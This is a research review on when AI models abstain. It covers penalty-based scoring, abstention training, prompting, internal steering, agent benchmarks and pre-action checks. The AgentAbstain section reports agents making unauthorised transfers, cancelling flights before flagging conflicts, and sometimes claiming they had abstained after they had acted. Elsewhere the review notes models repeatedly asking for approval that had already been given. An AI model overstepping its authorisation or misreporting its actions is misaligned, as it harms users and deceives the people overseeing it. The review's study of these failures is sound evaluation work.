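Wang and colleagues told ten models that a right answer would earn 1 point, a wrong one would lose a set number of points, and abstaining would earn nothing. At the highest penalty, 100 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% confident. The models still answered almost everything, even on Humanity's Last Exam, where most of their answers were wrong. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, which is correct because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right.

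To compare results across penalties, the researchers divided each score by 1 + λ. For a model that answers every question and is right with probability p, this gives

$$\frac{p-(1-p)\lambda}{1+\lambda}=p-\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

which is the model's accuracy minus the confidence threshold. The table shows results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 and above. The last column shows the score if a program applies the threshold to the model's stated confidence and ignores the model's own decision.

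| Model | Average stated confidence | Decisions that fit the model's own confidence | Scaled score | Scaled score with the threshold enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 40% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.85 | 62% | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.67 | 26% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.51 | 19% | −0.69 | −0.00 |

Enforcing the threshold improved all ten models' scores, but none rose above 0, the score a model would get by never answering. Their confidence was too high for the threshold to filter out enough errors. Overconfidence also explains why Gemini 2.5 Flash's decisions fit its confidence best. It often reported being nearly certain, and answering was the right choice if that confidence was accurate. A model that always reported certainty and always answered would fit perfectly.

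Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain had almost no effect. *Honesty over Accuracy* (Mohamadi, Wang and Li, 2025) reports a similar result for 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi-K2. On school maths problems, their abstention rates stayed near zero as the penalty for a wrong answer rose from 1 to 100.

### Why the contract experiment gave a better result

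Barkan and colleagues concluded that models' choices about coding contracts were consistent with maximising expected utility, given the models' own inflated estimates of success. This is compatible with the penalty results from Wang and colleagues because the two studies used different tests. Barkan and colleagues inferred each model's attitude to risk from its choices, so a model could pass with any stable confidence threshold. Wang and colleagues set the threshold from the stated penalty and checked whether the model followed it. A model that answers whenever its confidence is above 0.6 would pass the first test but fail the second at λ = 99, where answering with a confidence of 0.9 loses 9 points on average.

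The contract experiment also used different stakes, with a failed contract costing as much as a successful one earned, so λ was always 1. Wang and colleagues found that decisions mostly fit stated confidence when λ was 5 or less, since a confident model should usually answer at those penalties. The mismatch appeared at penalties of 10 and above, which the contract experiment didn't test.

The wording may also have mattered. Declining a contract is an ordinary business decision made before any work begins, while Wang and colleagues' prompt encouraged answering by calling the model an expert test-taker and telling it to "provide your best answer". Neither study varied these features separately, so their effects are unknown.

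### Scoring that rewards guessing

The models may abstain too rarely because training and benchmarks reward guessing, an argument Zong and colleagues take from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025). If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, guessing earns more on average than abstaining whenever the model has any chance of being right. On 100 questions where a model has a 10% chance of being right, guessing earns about 10 points and produces about 90 false answers.

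*Designing for Doubt* cites a finding that some graders of web agents give a score of zero both to an agent that abstains and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. Training or selecting agents on such scores does not favor abstaining over leaking the details.

### Training with a penalty for errors

Mohamadi and colleagues' method, Reinforced Hesitation, changes the scoring during training to +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. They trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on 80,000 logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, with a different λ for each copy.

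With λ = 0, the model almost never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With λ = 1, it solved 77.5%, abstained on 19.5%, and gave wrong or malformed answers to the remaining 3% or so. It abstained on about 60% of the harder puzzles but only about 10% of the easier ones, so it had learned to tell them apart. With λ = 10, it abstained on about 40% of all puzzles and got more than 99% of the rest right.

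When trained with λ = 20, the model abstained on every puzzle. This was a failure of training rather than a sensible response to the penalty, because abstaining earns 0 points, while the copy trained with λ = 10 averaged 0.56 points per puzzle when the researchers scored it with λ = 20. A likely cause is the same lack of feedback that can keep a refund agent too cautious. The training method compares several attempts at the same puzzle, and if all of them abstain, they earn the same score and the model has nothing to learn from.

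Each copy learned one fixed level of caution. The experiment didn't test whether a model can adjust its caution to a penalty stated in the prompt, so an operator whose tasks have different stakes might need a separate copy for each level.

Mohamadi and colleagues also asked the λ = 1 model again whenever it abstained, up to 64 times in total. This raised the share of right answers from 77.5% to 92.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong answers to about 7%, partly undoing the caution the model had learned. Asking again added about 4 wrong answers for every 15 right ones, so it is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about four times the reward for a right one.

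*AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, November 2026) needed far less training. Li and Gu observed that reasoning models often notice that a question lacks necessary information but invent the missing fact anyway. Qwen3-4B did so in more than 40% of the cases where it had noticed the gap. They trained it on a single problem, which asked for the cost of a phone call but left out the initial rate. The training moved its normal responses towards those it gave when told that it could abstain.

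After ten training updates, Qwen3-4B handled 86.1% of unanswerable test questions correctly, up from 47.0%, while its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 90.6% to 87.1%. Its overall accuracy was 86.6%, versus 81.9% for the untrained model when instructed to abstain if necessary. When the training problem was replaced with one of six others, overall accuracy ranged from 66.7% to 83.9%, so the typical benefit over a simple instruction may be small or nonexistent. The unanswerable questions were ones nobody could answer from the information given, and recognizing those is different from knowing when one's own answer is probably wrong.

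### What a better prompt can do

Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, changes only the prompt. The researchers asked the model for its confidence, told it the payoff for each outcome, including a small reward for abstaining, and gave it principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever the model answered "I don't know", they asked for its best guess to see whether abstaining had prevented an error or withheld a correct answer.

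On PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure facts, GPT-5 mini normally answered 97% of questions and got 53% of those answers wrong. With I-CALM, it answered 56% of questions and got 36% of those answers wrong. It withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and 19% of those that would have been right.

A program that withheld GPT-5 mini's least confident answers did slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% wrong at the same coverage, but I-CALM did better on the other two models. Zong and colleagues report that abstentions targeted errors 28.7% better on average, but most of this improvement came from Llama 3 8B, an old, small model. The changes were +78% for Llama, +16% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and −8% for GPT-5 mini.

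The researchers also tried extreme payoffs on GPT-5 mini, without the added principles.

| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 48% | 10% |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 47% | 9% |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | 78% | 32% |

GPT-5 mini did not abstain more when the penalty for a wrong answer rose a hundredfold, but it did when the reward for abstaining rose a hundredfold. It should have abstained far more in both cases. With a penalty of 100, it should have answered only when its confidence was at least 0.994, and with a reward of 40 for abstaining, it should never have answered. The prompt therefore made the model more selective without making it weigh the payoffs correctly. An operator would have to test how a prompt affects coverage and errors instead of relying on the numbers in it.

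### Does confidence drive abstention?

A model can ignore penalties and still use some internal sense of confidence. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) looked for this sense in four models, using 1,000 multiple-choice factual questions. The researchers first asked the questions without an option to abstain and calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the choices. They then repeated the questions with an option to abstain.

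GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions. Its confidence, measured earlier, predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily a search could find relevant text. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain when its confidence was about 77%.

However, GPT-4o made poor use of that confidence. It withheld more than half of its answers, but its accuracy on the rest rose only from about 64% to 69%. Its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90 on a separate set of questions. With that AUROC, and if the scores were normally distributed among right and among wrong answers, keeping only the most confident 43% of answers would have given an accuracy of about 94%. The prompt may be part of the reason, because it included a warning that some questions might have no correct option, when in fact every question had one.

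To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They calculated the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted it as the model ran. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, shifts in confidence accounted for 67% of the effect on abstention.

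This shows that researchers can control abstention by adjusting the model internally, but it is weaker evidence that the model's confidence in its answer determines whether it abstains. The model counted as highly confident when it gave its best answer a much higher probability than the abstain option, so the adjustment may have changed its tendency to abstain directly rather than through confidence. The 67% figure has the same weakness, because it measures the shift in probability from abstaining to answering, and the model abstains when abstaining is the most probable option.

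In their last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues gave the models an explicit confidence threshold instead of a penalty, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose. GPT-4o followed the threshold only loosely. When its confidence was 80% and the stated threshold was 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma 3 27B mostly ignored the original instruction and responded to the threshold only after the researchers reworded it. An operator who wants a model to take stakes into account could therefore calculate the threshold and state it to the model, but applying it in a separate program is more dependable.

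### Paired tasks for agents

An agent may need to abstain for reasons that don't arise with exam questions, such as a broken tool or a risk that appears halfway through a task. Liu and colleagues' *AgentAbstain* covers eight of these reasons, using 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated workplaces. The tasks in each pair are almost identical, but one is safe to complete and the other contains a single change that should make the agent refuse or ask. The table gives the average share of pairs that 17 models got fully right, with invented examples for the refund agent.

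| Reason to abstain | Example | When it can be noticed | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting evidence | Two records give different purchase prices | During the task | 28% |
| Conflicting instructions | "Refund in full, but keep the delivery fee" | Before | 33% |
| High stakes | A very large payment with no approval | Before | 36% |
| Ambiguous action | "Sort out this customer's order" | Before | 39% |
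| Missing detail | No order number | Before | 51% |
| Emerging risk | The account turns out to be under investigation | During | 55% |
| Tool failure | The payment check stops working | During | 56% |
| Insufficient tools | The agent has no way to pay by cheque | Before | 67% |

Scoring tasks in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, penalizes both too much and too little caution. An agent that always acts gets every safe task right and every unsafe one wrong, so it gets no pair fully right. An agent that always refuses also gets no pair fully right. An agent that acts at random with probability q gets a pair right with probability q(1 − q), which is at most 25%. A simple average over all the tasks would give each of these agents 50%.

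The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of pairs right, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 59.4%. Gemini acted correctly on 90.5% of the safe tasks and abstained correctly on 65.4% of the others, while Claude's figures were 76.5% and 79.0%. Which model is better depends on the work. If an agent should abstain on one task in twenty, and all failures to abstain do equal harm, Claude is the better choice only when each such failure does more than about 20 times as much harm as a failure on a safe task.

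A model's ability to do a task barely predicted its ability to recognise when not to do it. Gemini's pair score was close to 0.905 × 0.654 = 59.2%, the result expected if the two were independent. Newer versions of Claude and Gemini abstained more accurately than older ones, but newer versions of GPT-5 got better at acting and worse at abstaining. The newest models tested, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

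The models also refused about as often when a task would change something (63% of cases) as when it was only a request for information (62%). This fits the results on exam questions, where penalties did not affect their behavior.

### Noticing the problem after acting

The agents abstained properly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In another 17.8%, they took no harmful action but never explained that there was a problem, so the user might assume the work was done. They went ahead in 19.7%. In the remaining 2.6%, or 115 runs, they went ahead and then told the user they had abstained or refused.

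This last group is small but especially harmful, because the user has no reason to look for damage. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten runs where it should have abstained from changing something. In one task, seven models cancelled a customer's flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised $500 transfers after acknowledging that the tool for verifying them was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million, and only a low balance in the simulated account stopped them.

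When the reason to abstain appeared during a task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen that reason in a tool's output, so they weren't due to missing information. Part of the remedy is to change the order of the steps. An agent that looks for a replacement flight before cancelling the old one can still stop without harm, and a refund agent should finish its checks before it pays.

### Checks before each action

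An operator can also put a program between the agent and its tools. *Designing for Doubt* tested one with three checks. The first blocks a call if a required detail is missing. The second tries up to five times to confirm the current state of the system, for example whether a server is running. The third uses a separate model to check whether the user has approved this particular action.

The researchers used 144 scenarios about staff records and computer systems. The agent should have paused in 120 of them and had everything it needed in the other 24. The table compares these checks with no safety policy and with written instructions to pause when necessary. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, then the share of valid tasks completed.

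| Model | No policy | Instructions only | Checks before action |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53%, 79% | 83%, 4% | 90%, 92% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62%, 29% | 76%, 8% | 90%, 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80%, 46% | 82%, 63% | 91%, 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51%, 92% | 63%, 83% | 88%, 75% |

When given written instructions, GPT-4o and Claude kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The program's checks blocked 87.5% to 91% of hazardous actions across all seven models tested. Some of the remaining hazardous actions did no harm because the agent refused to take them, so there was no call to block.

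A program that only blocks actions can't make an agent complete more tasks, so the higher completion rates need another explanation. Claude's rise from 29% to 79% probably came from differences in the instructions. Llama's results give a clearer idea of how much blocking reduces task completion, with completed tasks falling from 22 to 18 out of 24. All the completion rates are uncertain because there were so few valid tasks. The 95% Wilson interval for 18 out of 24 is 55% to 88%, and the true uncertainty is greater because many scenarios were variations on the same few originals.

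Valid requests are usually far more common than hazardous ones, so unnecessary stops matter more than they appear to in the test. If 50 of the shop's next 1,000 requests are hazardous, checks that block 90% of hazardous requests would stop 45. At the completion rates in the table, between 79 and 238 of the 950 valid requests would also go unfinished. That many unfinished requests may be acceptable for large payments but not for labelling messages.

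### Agents in everyday use

In 2026, Anthropic studied how often its coding agent, Claude Code, stops to ask a question and how often people interrupt it. The study covered about 500,000 sessions, according to figure captions reproduced by MarketNews. Questions and interruptions both became more common as tasks grew more complex, but questions increased faster. Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?* reports that the agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the hardest tasks as on simple ones. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy* instead says that on complex tasks the agent asked more than twice as often as people interrupted it.

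A well-designed agent should ask more on harder tasks, but doing so doesn't prove that it asked at the right moments. According to Darwin AI, the agent most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), and it stopped less often to clarify a vague request (13%). People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context (32% of interruptions). Those interruptions are the best sign of questions the agent should have asked but didn't.

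Interruptions are also hard to use as a measure of trust. According to jc-aiwiki, they rose from 5% among newer users to about 9% among experienced ones, who also let the agent run without approving each step. Experienced users may have interrupted more because they were watching for problems instead.

Abstaining is most useful when it comes with a reason that a person or another model can act on. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied Shopify's assistant for merchants, in which a central model passes requests to smaller specialised ones. They trained the smaller models to report when a request was ambiguous, lacked information, needed an ability they didn't have or belonged to another model. The central model could then ask the merchant to clarify or send the request elsewhere.

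The share of responses that passed rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. Of the 4,000 test requests, 476, or about 12%, called for abstention. Better abstention could explain the whole gain only if the share of those requests handled correctly had risen by 87 percentage points, so the training probably improved ordinary answers as well.
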